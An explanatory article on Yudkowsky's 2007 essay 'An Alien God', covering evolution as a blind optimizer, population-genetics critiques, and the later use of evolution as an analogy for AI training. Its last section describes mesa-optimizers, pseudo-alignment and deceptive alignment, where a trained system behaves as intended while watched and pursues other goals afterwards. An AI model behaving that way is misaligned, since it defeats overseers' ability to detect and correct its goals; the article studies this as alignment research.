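# "An Alien God": Eliezer Yudkowsky on evolution as a blind designer, and the comparison with AI training

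## What does "An Alien God" argue?

*An Alien God* is an essay about evolution that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 2 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about bias and self-deception. It argues that living things do have a designer, natural selection, which has no mind, foresight or kindness. Yudkowsky writes that if natural selection were a god, it would be Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, rather than the God of the Bible.

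Yudkowsky is better known for his warnings about artificial intelligence. When the journalist John Horgan asked him what he tells people at parties, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, his answers included "decision theorist" and cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An Alien God* does not discuss AI. Other writings made evolution a stock example of how AI training can go wrong. The essay now opens "The Simple Math of Evolution", a run of posts within the Sequences, the several hundred essays on reasoning, science and the mind that Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s. The Sequences became the core reading of the web forum LessWrong.

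### Natural selection, fitness and optimization

Natural selection is the process by which genes that cause more copies of themselves become more common in a population. Genes vary because copying errors (mutations) occur from one generation to the next, and some variants change how many young their carriers have. If snakes with a slightly louder rattle have slightly more young than other snakes, and the young inherit the louder rattle, that alone is enough to make it more common in the next generation.

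Counting only an organism's own offspring misses part of this, because relatives carry many of the same genes. Biologists therefore use inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism's genes spread through both its own offspring and its relatives. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that makes its carrier give up one unit of resources so that a brother receives three. The brother has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the same gene, so the expected gain to copies of the gene is 3 × ½ = 1.5, against the carrier's loss of 1. The gene spreads even though the carrier is worse off. A gift of two units would only break even, and three units would be too few for a half-brother, whose chance of having inherited the gene is one in four (0.75 against 1). This calculation is strictly correct only if the units are expected offspring. Yudkowsky's units are resources, and how much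 they increase a brother's expected offspring depends on how much he already has.

An optimization process is anything, with or without a mind, that reliably produces outcomes scoring high on some measure. Examples include an engineer improving a bridge design and natural selection, whose measure is inclusive genetic fitness.

### The wrong kind of designer

Before Darwin, the fit between animals and their ways of life was a puzzle. A rabbit's legs suit running, and a fox's jaws suit tearing, far too well to be an accident. The English clergyman William Paley argued in 1802 that anyone who found a watch would infer a watchmaker, and that the same inference holds for living things. Yudkowsky grants that this was a reasonable hypothesis at the time. But he objects that people who reason this way choose their examples selectively, and that nature as a whole points to a very different designer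 from the one Paley imagined.

Foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits seem well designed to escape foxes. Nobody who builds a toaster oven includes one part to carry electricity to the coils and another to block it. Yudkowsky suggests that if gods designed living things, there must be many gods with conflicting aims, which would count in favour of Hinduism or Shinto over Christianity. He wondered whether anyone had made this point before, and a reader commenting on *An Alien God* replied that David Hume had made it in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*.

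Another reader objected that toasters do contain a part that cuts off the current, a thermostatic switch that releases the latch. Yudkowsky answered that this is control, not conflict, since the power circuit does nothing to bypass the open latch. That seems right, because the switch and the coils both help make toast, while the fox's jaws and the rabbit's legs have no shared purpose.

Paley's God was also supposed to be good. Ichneumon wasps paralyse their prey with a sting, and their larvae then eat it alive. Darwin wrote that he could not persuade himself that a "beneficent and omnipotent God" had designed such a thing. Yudkowsky remarks, half-jokingly, that the wasps are evidence for Manichaeism, the belief in an evil power alongside the good one.

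### The Evolution Fairy

The modern reader expects the word "evolution" at this point, and Yudkowsky thinks many people use it as their ancestors used "God", to name whatever gives nature its purpose. He cites Storm, a character in the X-Men films who gains the power to throw lightning bolts through a single mutation. He writes that "the strength of a theory is not what it allows, but what it prohibits", so a theory that could explain Storm would be worthless because it could explain anything.

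His example of a prohibition comes from the biologist George Williams, who observed in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of people. Natural selection cannot produce a rattle for that reason, because helping people does not in itself spread the genes for the rattle. The rattle must have helped those genes to spread, perhaps because predators learned to keep clear of it or because it drew attackers towards the tail. Williams noted that the outcome of a fight between a dog and a viper depends a good deal on which end the dog seizes first.

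A commenter complained that such accounts are explanations after the fact. This is a fair criticism of each particular story about the rattle, and Yudkowsky does not choose between them. But the prohibition holds whichever story is true, so the criticism does not apply to it.

Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake the "Evolution Fairy", an imaginary agent who looks over the living world, decides what would be a good idea and promotes the genes for it. Hardly anyone believes in such an agent, but people reason as if it existed when they ask which genes are "helpful" without asking what they help. The only kind of help that counts is a gene's effect on the number of its own copies, and no outside agent judges that effect.

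Without the fairy, the war between foxes and rabbits is no longer puzzling. Yudkowsky describes separate "evolutions", one for each breeding population. Genes for catching rabbits spread among foxes while genes for dodging foxes spread among rabbits, and no single process balances the two animals' interests.

The cruelty has the same source. An elephant starves to death when its last set of teeth wears out. It will have no more young however it dies, so a quick or painless death would not reduce its reproduction. The wasp could also anaesthetise its prey as well as paralyse it, with hardly any effect on its own reproduction. A human opponent in a negotiation would concede such points at once. But Yudkowsky writes, "There's no advocate for the elephants anywhere in the system." A painless death would have to evolve through many small genetic changes, and even if these did no harm to reproduction,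 selection would favour none of them, because none would leave more young elephants behind.

Yudkowsky also explains why people get this wrong so often. Humans commonly decide what they want first and look for a justification afterwards, like an employee who presents a pet project as the boss's priority. Amateur biologists do the same with evolution. They think of an improvement they would like to see, then find reasons why it would raise reproductive fitness. Natural selection did not produce its results that way, so their predictions fail.

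### No foresight

Two examples from the human body carry the case that natural selection cannot plan. An engineer, Yudkowsky says, would have made taste depend on need. Cheeseburgers would be delicious to someone short of fat, and lettuce would be delicious to someone who was growing obese or lacked vitamins. But calories were reliably scarce where humans evolved, and genes for loving them spread. No provision exists for the day when the scarcity ended. (A commenter objected that the body does produce cravings for some of the nutrients it lacks.)

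The other example is the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In humans, the light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that serve them, and those nerves must pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Some other animals have evolved retinas the right way round. A human engineer who noticed the fault could turn the cells and reroute the nerves in one revision, but no single mutation does both. A mutation that turned the cells without rerouting the nerves would blind its carrier, and the gene would disappear, however good the finished eye might have been. Organisms are, in Yudkowsky's words, "the embodied history of which organisms did in fact survive and reproduce", regardless of what would have been prudent.

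### Closer to God than to chance

After discussing bad design in evolution, Yudkowsky compares the theologians who argued for a creator with the people who once thought that life simply happened, and that mice arose from straw and dirty shirts. He judges the theologians closer to the truth, because living things did need an optimization process to produce them, and evolution is more like a god than like random noise.

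His reason is that mutation is random and selection is not. There is a "non-zero statistical correlation" between having a gene and reproducing, and over a few million years it adds up. Biologists have an exact form of this idea in the Price equation. niplav, in *Rationalist Gods*, a catalogue of the deities that bloggers in Yudkowsky's circle have adopted, gives the equation as the whole entry for Azathoth. In slightly tidied notation:

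Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is selection. It depends on the covariance between trait and fitness, which measures how much the two rise and fall together, and it is zero if they are unrelated. The second term covers changes between parents and offspring, such as mutation, and neither term on the right represents a goal or a plan.

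Yudkowsky argues that evolution is closer to God than to entropy, though one commenter was not persuaded. He is right if a god is defined by making intricate things that work, but if a god must also intend to make them, evolution is no closer to God than entropy is. He recognizes this and describes both the similarities and the differences. Evolution has no body, works everywhere in nature, is billions of years old, and was made by nobody, all of which people have said about God. But it also has no mind, is divided against itself, and "isn't nice".

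That is why he compares evolution to Azathoth rather than to Jehovah, who plans, commands and loves. In Lovecraft's fiction, Azathoth is the supreme deity, a mindless thing at the centre of the universe for whom other mindless things play flutes. The name is useful in teaching because people who have learned to say that evolution has no mind often still picture a helpful spirit that looks after each species, and a monstrous god is harder to mistake for one. Azathoth resembles evolution in being mindless and indifferent, but it also stands for chaos, and Yudkowsky has just argued that selection is not chaotic.

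The essay ends by mocking believers who say that they hold only to a vague higher power, or that they are waiting with an open mind for science to find God. Yudkowsky says science has found the maker of humans, but these believers did not recognise it because they were waiting for one particular God all along. He then boasts, "I like having a Creator I can outwit. Beats being a pet." He is glad that the creator was Azathoth and not Odin, since a creator without foresight cannot predict what its creatures will do or punish them for it. Humans can look ahead and change several things at once, so they can correct what selection left wrong. For example, a vet can give an old elephant a painless death, which evolution did not provide.

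### Religious replies

*Evolution as God?* (2007), a post on the blog Liberty Corner, objected on the day of publication by asking where the matter evolution works on came from, and where the laws of physics that allow evolution came from. *An Alien God* doesn't answer these questions, but its main argument doesn't depend on them, because it is about what made organisms, not what made physics. Someone who believes that God wrote the laws of physics can accept everything Yudkowsky says about biology, but still has to explain why an all-knowing God would write laws that he knew would produce the wasps.

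Lincoln Cannon (2008), in *Looking for God in the Wrong Places*, agrees that anyone who looks for God in whatever made everything from scratch will not find Judeo-Christian values there. But he argues that the Bible, and especially Mormon scripture, describe God less as an absolute creator than as an organizer who works towards a goal with the materials available. This God is like a gardener in a vineyard that already exists, or a parent who tries to persuade children to be kind and weeps when they are cruel.

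A limited God does escape Darwin's complaint, which was about an omnipotent one. But the wasps are still a problem, because Yudkowsky thinks mercy would have been easy, and Cannon would need to explain why the gardener couldn't provide it. Cannon's last step is the least secure, because it draws a nearly certain conclusion from two possibilities. He writes that the God of scripture is perhaps what humanity will become, and that this future may seed many others like it, in which case humans today are almost certainly the product of such seeding.

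### Deep atheism and Moloch

In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on the attitude to the world behind Yudkowsky's examples of starving elephants and wasps, more than on whether Yudkowsky is right about God. He calls this attitude "deep atheism". A deep atheist rejects the all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good God, as a shallow atheist does, but also stops trusting other things that people rely on in God's place, including nature and intelligence alone. Carlsmith traces Yudkowsky's fear of AI to his view that being intelligent does not make a mind good.

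Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this. If a good God made everything, there is reason to expect anything that exists to be good at bottom. Without such a God, that reason disappears. Being good means being a particular way, and most things are not any given particular way, so the default guess about an unfamiliar thing is that it is indifferent. He admits that this is far from rigorous. It depends on what one values: if a good world is merely one without suffering, a box of shaken sand is good. Evidence can also quickly overturn a default guess. Nature produced human beings, the love and friendship they care about, and the pity that makes a reader of *An Alien God* recoil from the wasp.

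In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith connects deep atheism with "Meditations on Moloch", which the blogger Scott Alexander published in July 2014. Alexander uses Moloch, a god to whom the ancients were said to sacrifice children, as a name for competition that nobody controls. When competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value, those who do so tend to win, and the rest must follow or lose. Fishing fleets empty a sea this way, even though every captain would prefer it full. Alexander named a mindless system after a god for the same reason Yudkowsky did. In a passage quoted in *Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's selection of excerpts, he explains that picturing such a system as a person makes it easier to see how unlike a person it is. The habit spread, and LessWrong now has a tag for it, *Eldritch Analogies*, with Azathoth and Moloch as its main entries.

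Carlsmith is wary of this distrust because a person who thinks nothing in the world can be relied on will be tempted to take control of all of it. Alexander's remedy for Moloch is a "Gardener over the entire universe" who would look after human values, and he acknowledges that a single power able to coordinate everything brings the risk of a Stalin. Yudkowsky's pleasure in a creator he can outwit reflects a similar but much milder wish for control.

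Alexander later wrote a gentler version of the story in his fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), where living things are the slaves of a Goddess of Cancer, whose one command is to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival sings to them of beehives, anthills, families and friendship. They long for these things but answer that they cannot have them, because of what made them. Yudkowsky's arithmetic for a gene that helps a brother suggests that they were too pessimistic, since natural selection can itself favour sacrifice within a family.

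## Is natural selection as blind, slow and wasteful as the essay says?

The day after *An Alien God* appeared, Yudkowsky published *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which puts numbers on the inefficiency of natural selection. Those numbers are standard population genetics and are mostly correct. A day later he calculated his own upper limit on how much useful information a genome can contain, but it turned out to be wrong.

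### How slowly a useful gene spreads

Suppose a mutation appears in one member of a population of N, and its carriers have on average 1 + s times as many children as everyone else. Fixation is the point at which the new gene variant has spread to every member of the population. Two formulas give the chance of getting there and the time it takes:

Probability of fixation ≈ 2s

Generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

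A mutation with a 3% advantage (s = 0.03), which Yudkowsky notes is large for a mutation, has a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population of 100,000. The other 94% of such mutations die out, mostly in the first few generations, when the few carriers can easily die or stay childless for reasons unrelated to the gene. If the gene survives, it takes 2 × 11.5 / 0.03, or about 768 generations, to spread to everyone. For humans, at 25 years a generation, that is roughly 19,000 years.

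The time depends only weakly on population size, because the gene spreads by compound growth. It takes about ln(N)/s generations to get from one carrier to half the population, and as long again to spread to the rest, because the last non-carriers decline as slowly as the first carriers multiplied. A population of 500,000 needs 875 generations instead of 768. Reducing the advantage has a much larger effect. At 1%, a population of a million needs 2,763 generations.

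The formula 2s, which goes back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in 1927, is an approximation for small advantages in large populations. For a 3% advantage it gives 6%, close to the 5.8% or so from Haldane's full calculation. For a 50% advantage it gives 100%, while the true chance is about 58%. The formula also fails when the advantage is tiny, because even a useless mutation can spread by luck. Its chance of doing so is one divided by the number of copies of the gene in the population, or one in 200,000 for 100,000 people with two copies each. For an advantage of one in a million, 2s gives one in 500,000, which would make a useful gene less likely to spread than a useless one. The formula works when s is well below 1 but well above 1/N, where N is the population size. It doesn't work for a recessive gene, because the first carriers have only one copy and gain nothing from it.

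A lost mutation can happen again, but Yudkowsky estimates that a particular mutation occurs only about once in a hundred generations in a population of a million. Each occurrence has a 6% chance of taking hold, so the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations, longer than the 921 it then needs to spread.

Evolution is slower still when an organ depends on several genes working together, as most do. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% advantage to animals that also carry gene A, and none to the rest. When 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 5% × 1% = 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once every animal carries A, the chance is 10%. So B usually spreads only after A has, and a third gene that depends on B usually spreads only after B. The order is less strict than Yudkowsky makes it sound, because B becomes more useful as A spreads, and its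 average advantage is already 2.5% when half the population carries A. But at a thousand generations or so per step, a complicated mechanism takes a very long time to evolve, while a human programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

Other species cannot copy the result, either. A better snake venom does nothing for foxes. (Bacteria are an exception, since they sometimes pick up genes from one another.)

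### The 25-megabyte bound

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky started from the number of offspring available for selection. If two parents have sixteen children and the population stays the same size, two of the sixteen, or one in eight, go on to reproduce. In information theory, one bit rules out half the possibilities, so one in eight is three bits of selection. For mammals, he estimated about one bit per generation for the whole population.

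Much of this selection has to go to removing copying errors. Yudkowsky used an old rule, "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying introduces them. A mutation that kills its carrier at once causes one death. One that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills any, so it also causes one death. Every meaningful base (a single letter of DNA) therefore needs the same amount of selection to preserve it, however little it matters. With one bit of selection and an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per base per generation, he concluded that a mammal could maintain at most about 10⁸ meaningful bases. At two bits per base, that is 25 megabytes, or about a thirtieth of the human genome.

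A commenter pointed Yudkowsky to work by the physicist David MacKay, who modelled a population in which each gene is either good or bad and fitness is the number of good ones. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation. If parents mix their genes, it can gain about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Another reader, Wei Dai, gave an example in which two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Two of their four children get 110 good genes and 90 bad ones, while the other two get 90 good and 110 bad and die without reproducing. The surviving children therefore each have 10 fewer bad genes than their parents after one generation.

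Yudkowsky had also written a simulation to check his bound, and its results contradicted the bound. At an error rate of 0.1 per site, the population should have kept 10 sites in working order, but it kept 20. Dai rewrote the program to run faster and found that the maintainable information grew with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate quadrupled it. In one run with 1,000 animals, 1,000 sites and an error rate of 0.005, about 947 sites stayed good, where the bound would have allowed 200. When another reader changed the program so that each child had only one parent, halving the error rate only roughly doubled the number of sites kept, as the bound predicted. The population kept 6 sites at an error rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025.

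Yudkowsky warned readers at the top of the essay not to cite the calculation. He still thought some limit existed, as earlier biologists had argued.

Yudkowsky later explained the mistake in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Even if each mutation leads to one death, one death can remove many mutations. Sexual reproduction distributes harmful mutations unevenly, and the children who get the most are the most likely to die. If the average animal has 100 of them, shuffled at random, the number in each animal typically varies by about √100 = 10. Removing the worse half of the population then lowers the average by about 8, so the population can absorb about eight new harmful mutations per animal in each generation. Real selection does not remove exactly the worst half, as this calculation assumes, but the calculation is enough to break the bound.

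### Worden's limit and later work

Yudkowsky took the idea of about one bit per generation from a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, who still defends it. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) measures information in bodies and behaviour instead of in DNA. A species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. If each pair has n offspring, the long-run gain is at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three for sixteen. He argues that this limit holds whether or not the species reproduces sexually.

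His main complaint is that MacKay simply adds up the effects of good genes. In a chain of chemical reactions every enzyme has to work, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. This is a good objection where one fault is fatal, but it is much weaker for small faults. If every good gene multiplies fitness by 1.01, ranking animals by fitness gives the same order as ranking them by their number of good genes, and MacKay's argument still holds.

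Later work in population genetics has mostly contradicted a general limit of one bit. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins imagines an imprisoned geneticist who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies, one of which a friend outside catches and sequences. The longest message she can send is the most information that selection can put into a genome. With sexual reproduction and a large enough population, this maximum grows as 1/u², where u is the mutation rate, compared with only roughly 1/u without sex. She can send the most information with a very long genome in which selection makes each site only slightly more likely to have one DNA letter than another.

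Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. For a given amount of variation in fitness, a population of N can gain up to N times as much information as the early limits allowed, provided that selection on each site is weak. Strong selection is more wasteful because much of its effect is on how quickly a gene spreads, rather than on whether it takes over the population. The earlier limits were stricter because they left out chance. In theory, the new bound would let humans gain about 600 bits per generation for a million generations. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains.

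Estimates of human mutation rates also conflict with the old arithmetic. A limit of 10⁸ bases, at an error rate of 10⁻⁸, amounts to one new harmful mutation per child. *The Case for Junk DNA* cites estimates from 2.1 to 10. Under the traditional model, according to *Mutation load under additive fitness effects*, even 2.2 would require each woman to bear about 18 children to keep the population steady.

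Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, think such calculations use the wrong standard. The calculations compare the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, and nobody like that has ever lived. Suppose a quarter of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1% when a person has two copies. A person with no harmful mutations would then be about 3,000 times as fit as the average, but the fittest person likely among a billion people would be only 2.7 times as fit. Mutation therefore does not impose a low limit on the amount of functional DNA.

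Selection may still preserve only a small share of the human genome. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues cite comparisons between species that suggest 3–15%. Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes is about 3%, and 15% would be about 110 megabytes. He may well have been right that most human DNA is junk, although his calculation did not show it.

Harmful mutations slow adaptation. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulated populations with 2 to 10 new harmful mutations per genome in each generation. The populations survived but adapted 13–55% more slowly to a changing environment, because much of the selection went into offsetting the damage. This burden depends partly on which individuals fail to reproduce. A stag that never mates passes on none of his mutations, and the hinds still have as many fawns. But *Do slower movers have lower reproductive success and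 higher mutation load?* lists experiments for and against the idea that competition between males clears harmful mutations.

### The retina and the cheeseburger

Biologists have found more advantages in the layout of the human retina than *An Alien God* mentions. The retina's light-sensitive cells use a lot of energy, and because they sit behind the nerves, they are next to a layer that feeds them, recycles their pigment and clears away their worn-out parts. Kristian Franze and colleagues showed in 2007 that long cells running through the retina, called Müller cells, guide light past the nerves like optical fibres. In *Is Our Retina Really Upside Down?* (2022), Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson argued that the arrangement also saves space, because the nerve cells fit into a gap that the eye needs anyway between the lens and the light-sensitive layer. They argued that this matters most in very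 small eyes.

So calling the human retina the wrong way round is too simple. But the blind spot is still a drawback, and octopuses see well without one. Yudkowsky's underlying point, that selection cannot redesign an eye in one step, holds either way.

His other example is weaker, because the taste of food depends to a fair extent on the body's needs. In *Physiological Role of Pleasure* (1971), the physiologist Michel Cabanac reported that hungry people found sugar water pleasant, but found it unpleasant after swallowing a large dose of glucose. Rats short of salt eagerly drink brine they would normally refuse. Rats that lack vitamin B1, however, do not seem to taste which food contains it. They learn to avoid the diet that made them ill, and they try new foods.

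The body mostly lacks a strong brake on long-term excess. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin. A fall in leptin makes people hungry, but high leptin does little to curb the appetite of most people with obesity. The cheeseburger loses its appeal after a big lunch and regains it by dinner, however much fat the eater already has. This fits Yudkowsky's explanation that starvation was the usual danger where humans evolved.

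### Wade's beetles

Some biologists hoped that selection among whole groups would produce gentler results than selection among individuals and their genes. They expected predators to limit their own breeding, because groups that did so would avoid running out of prey and outlast groups that did not. Yudkowsky ridiculed this idea and answered it with an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade. Wade had selected flour beetles for small populations, and according to Yudkowsky the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae".

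Wade described the experiment in a 1976 paper, *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium*. Each treatment had 48 populations, each begun with 16 adults. After 37 days Wade counted the adults. In one treatment he started the next 48 populations with beetles from the largest populations, and in another with beetles from the smallest. In a control treatment every population supplied the founders of its own successor, so selection acted only among individuals.

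*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* also reports that after nine rounds, the lines selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The control populations fell from more than 200 to about 50. Selection among individuals was therefore shrinking the populations by itself, and selection among groups for large size was strong enough to prevent most of the decline.

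Wade measured cannibalism and thought it explained part of the difference between the lines, along with changes in fertility, body weight and speed of development. But Carlsmith looked up the paper and found that adults from the small-population lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls, and at about the same rates as adults from the large-population lines. He found nothing in it about female larvae. Yudkowsky may have had another paper in mind, as Carlsmith allows, but the one he cited does not support his claim, and its cannibalism results suggest the opposite.

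Wade's success was not a fluke. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, which argues for group selection, cites a review by Wade's student Charles Goodnight, who concluded that it had worked in every laboratory experiment. In a laboratory, however, the experimenter keeps the groups apart and decides which ones found the next generation. In the wild, animals move between groups and blur the differences, and groups often last for many generations, so selection among them is usually slower and weaker. Group selection could give old elephants a painless death only if herds whose old members died painlessly outlasted other herds, and it is hard to see why they would.

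## How did evolution become an example of AI training going wrong?

*An Alien God* is about natural selection as a designer. Later in November 2007, Yudkowsky published two essays about the minds it produces. He argued that natural selection favors only the spread of genes, but has built creatures who want many other things and almost never want to spread their genes. Writers on AI later used this as a warning, because AI systems also come from a process that rewards one thing.

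### Taste buds and screwdrivers

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, published on 11 November, draws on a 1992 chapter by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A fitness-maximizer would be an organism that aims to spread its genes and does whatever achieves that best. An adaptation-executer acts on traits that once spread its ancestors' genes, without having that aim. Yudkowsky thinks all organisms, including people, are best understood as adaptation-executers.

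Yudkowsky's main example is ice cream, and the reasoning is the same as for the cheeseburger in *An Alien God*. A scoop has more sugar, fat and salt than anything people could find fifty thousand years ago, and people today love it even where extra calories do more harm than good. He remarks that anyone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

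He compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not change shape when someone tries it on a flat-head screw. The purpose of turning screws existed only in the designer's mind. The taste bud had no designer with a purpose in mind. It exists because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate it and had children. They passed on a chemical sensor connected to the brain's learning circuits, which makes a person want more of whatever has just tasted good. The sensor works the same way even if eating chocolate makes someone fat, and they get fewer dates and eventually have fewer children as a result.

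Nobody works out what would have suited their ancestors, and modern people eat foods, such as chocolate, that hunter-gatherers didn't have. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is close, but still wrong, to say that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a band of hunter-gatherers.

### Why people do not aim at fitness

People can plan, however, so selection could in principle have given them the single goal of reproducing and left the rest to reasoning. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky writes that such creatures would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had concluded that they needed food to do so. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself. Some people object that a creature with no hunger would starve. Yudkowsky answers that it would eat, so long as it valued reproduction and knew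 that it couldn't reproduce if it starved.

He gives two reasons why no such creature evolved. One is that inclusive genetic fitness is a difficult idea. Nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently understood many of the things that affect it, such as trading favours with non-relatives. An early human who tried to maximize it without that knowledge would have done badly.

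The other reason is the order in which the brain's abilities evolved. Long before any animal could plan months ahead, animals learned from rewards. These animals could not work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that lasts through winter and lets them mate in spring and have young in summer. But they could learn that apples taste good, and genes that made apples taste good spread. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal would have meant rebuilding the whole system at once, which selection could not do, just as it could not turn the retina around.

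Yudkowsky called the result "a thousand shards of desire", including love of children, status, music, sugar and learning for its own sake. The word "godshatter" comes from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where it means fragments of a god's mind left inside a human being.

Contraception is the clearest case, because it lets people enjoy sex without having children. Even people who know why sex evolved to be pleasurable use contraception. Scott Alexander writes in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) that he wants children because he likes them, but has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, which would spread his genes much further.

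That observation is hard to dispute. Yudkowsky's explanation for it is plausible but harder to test, because human intelligence evolved only once.

### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

Yudkowsky regarded natural selection and intelligence as two kinds of optimization process. In another essay in the Sequences, he noted that this was an approximation, because neither evolution nor humans have fully consistent preferences. If evolution is one optimization process among several, what happened to it might also happen to others, including AI training.

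The idea predates the 2007 essays. The LessWrong Wiki's history traces something similar to Wei Dai, who raised it on the mailing list SL4 on 31 December 2003 under the heading "'friendly' humans?". Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), gave the idea a name in about 2016. Its page *Optimization daemons* defines a daemon as a new optimizer that emerges inside a system under heavy optimization, and counts humans as daemons of natural selection. In a hypothetical AI case, an AI works hard at improving one of its own components, and the component becomes an optimizer with its own goal and takes over.

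In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the terms that are now standard. They wanted to replace "daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the problem sound too human.

They were mainly concerned with neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network: it adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce a measured error. Each step follows the rule

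new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and L, the loss, is the measured error. ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards a lower loss, and η sets the size of the step. Programmers choose the loss and the training data. They do not write the parameters, and at the end of training they may not know how the network does what it does.

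Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not searching for anything, so it is not an optimizer. Nor are most image classifiers, or plants. A person planning dinner is. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers with two objectives, and Hubinger and colleagues named each of them. (*Mesa*, they explain, is Greek for "below", as *meta* is for "above".)

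| Term | Meaning | In AI training | In evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | The process that selects or trains a system | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
| Base objective | What that process selects for | Low loss or high reward | Inclusive genetic fitness |
| Mesa-optimizer | A trained system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective | A network that plans | A human brain |
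| Mesa-objective | What the trained system pursues | Whatever goal the network has learned | Food, sex, friendship, status and so on |

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match that base objective. Alexander's example is a strawberry-picking robot. Outer alignment fails if its makers reward it for picking strawberries but forget to say when to stop, since it might then turn the whole world into strawberries. Inner alignment fails if the robot instead learns to throw red things at the brightest object nearby, because its bucket always gleamed in the sun during training.

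Evolution is an example only of the inner problem. Nobody chose inclusive genetic fitness as a measure in the hope of getting something else.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, a case showing that something can happen. They did not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny, and they based their main arguments on how machine learning works.

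### The red doors

In one of their examples, which doesn't involve biology, an agent learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors are the only red things. An agent whose goal is to reach doors will therefore behave the same way in these mazes as one whose goal is to reach red things, and both will earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which of the two training has produced.

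The agent now faces a maze with a blue door and a red box. By the original measure, the door is worth 1 and the box 0, but an agent that wants red things values them the other way around. Hubinger and colleagues call the agent robustly aligned if it goes to the door and pseudo-aligned if it goes to the box, because in the second case its goal matched the intended one only in training. The agent might also reach neither, which would be ordinary incompetence. The pseudo-aligned agent is more worrying because it is still good at mazes and uses that skill to reach the wrong thing.

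Contraception affected humans the way the blue door affects this agent. As long as sex regularly led to children, a desire for sex spread genes almost as well as a desire for children would have. Once people could have sex without having children, it became clear that they had been pursuing sex.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a capable system understands that it is in training and behaves as its makers want so that they will not change its goals. Alexander's robot might put its strawberries in the bucket while people were watching and throw them at streetlights once they stopped. Evolution offers no example of this, because no human ancestor knew about natural selection and so none could have tried to mislead it.

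### Possible, likely and sudden

People who cite evolution as a warning about AI often make three claims at once. They say that a trained system can end up with a goal different from the one it was trained on, that it probably will, and that the difference will appear suddenly as the system becomes more capable.

The example of evolution best supports the claim that this kind of failure is possible, since one case is enough to show that. Hubinger and colleagues used it to argue for little more. In 2019 they wrote that no existing system was a dangerous mesa-optimizer and that nobody knew whether future systems would be.

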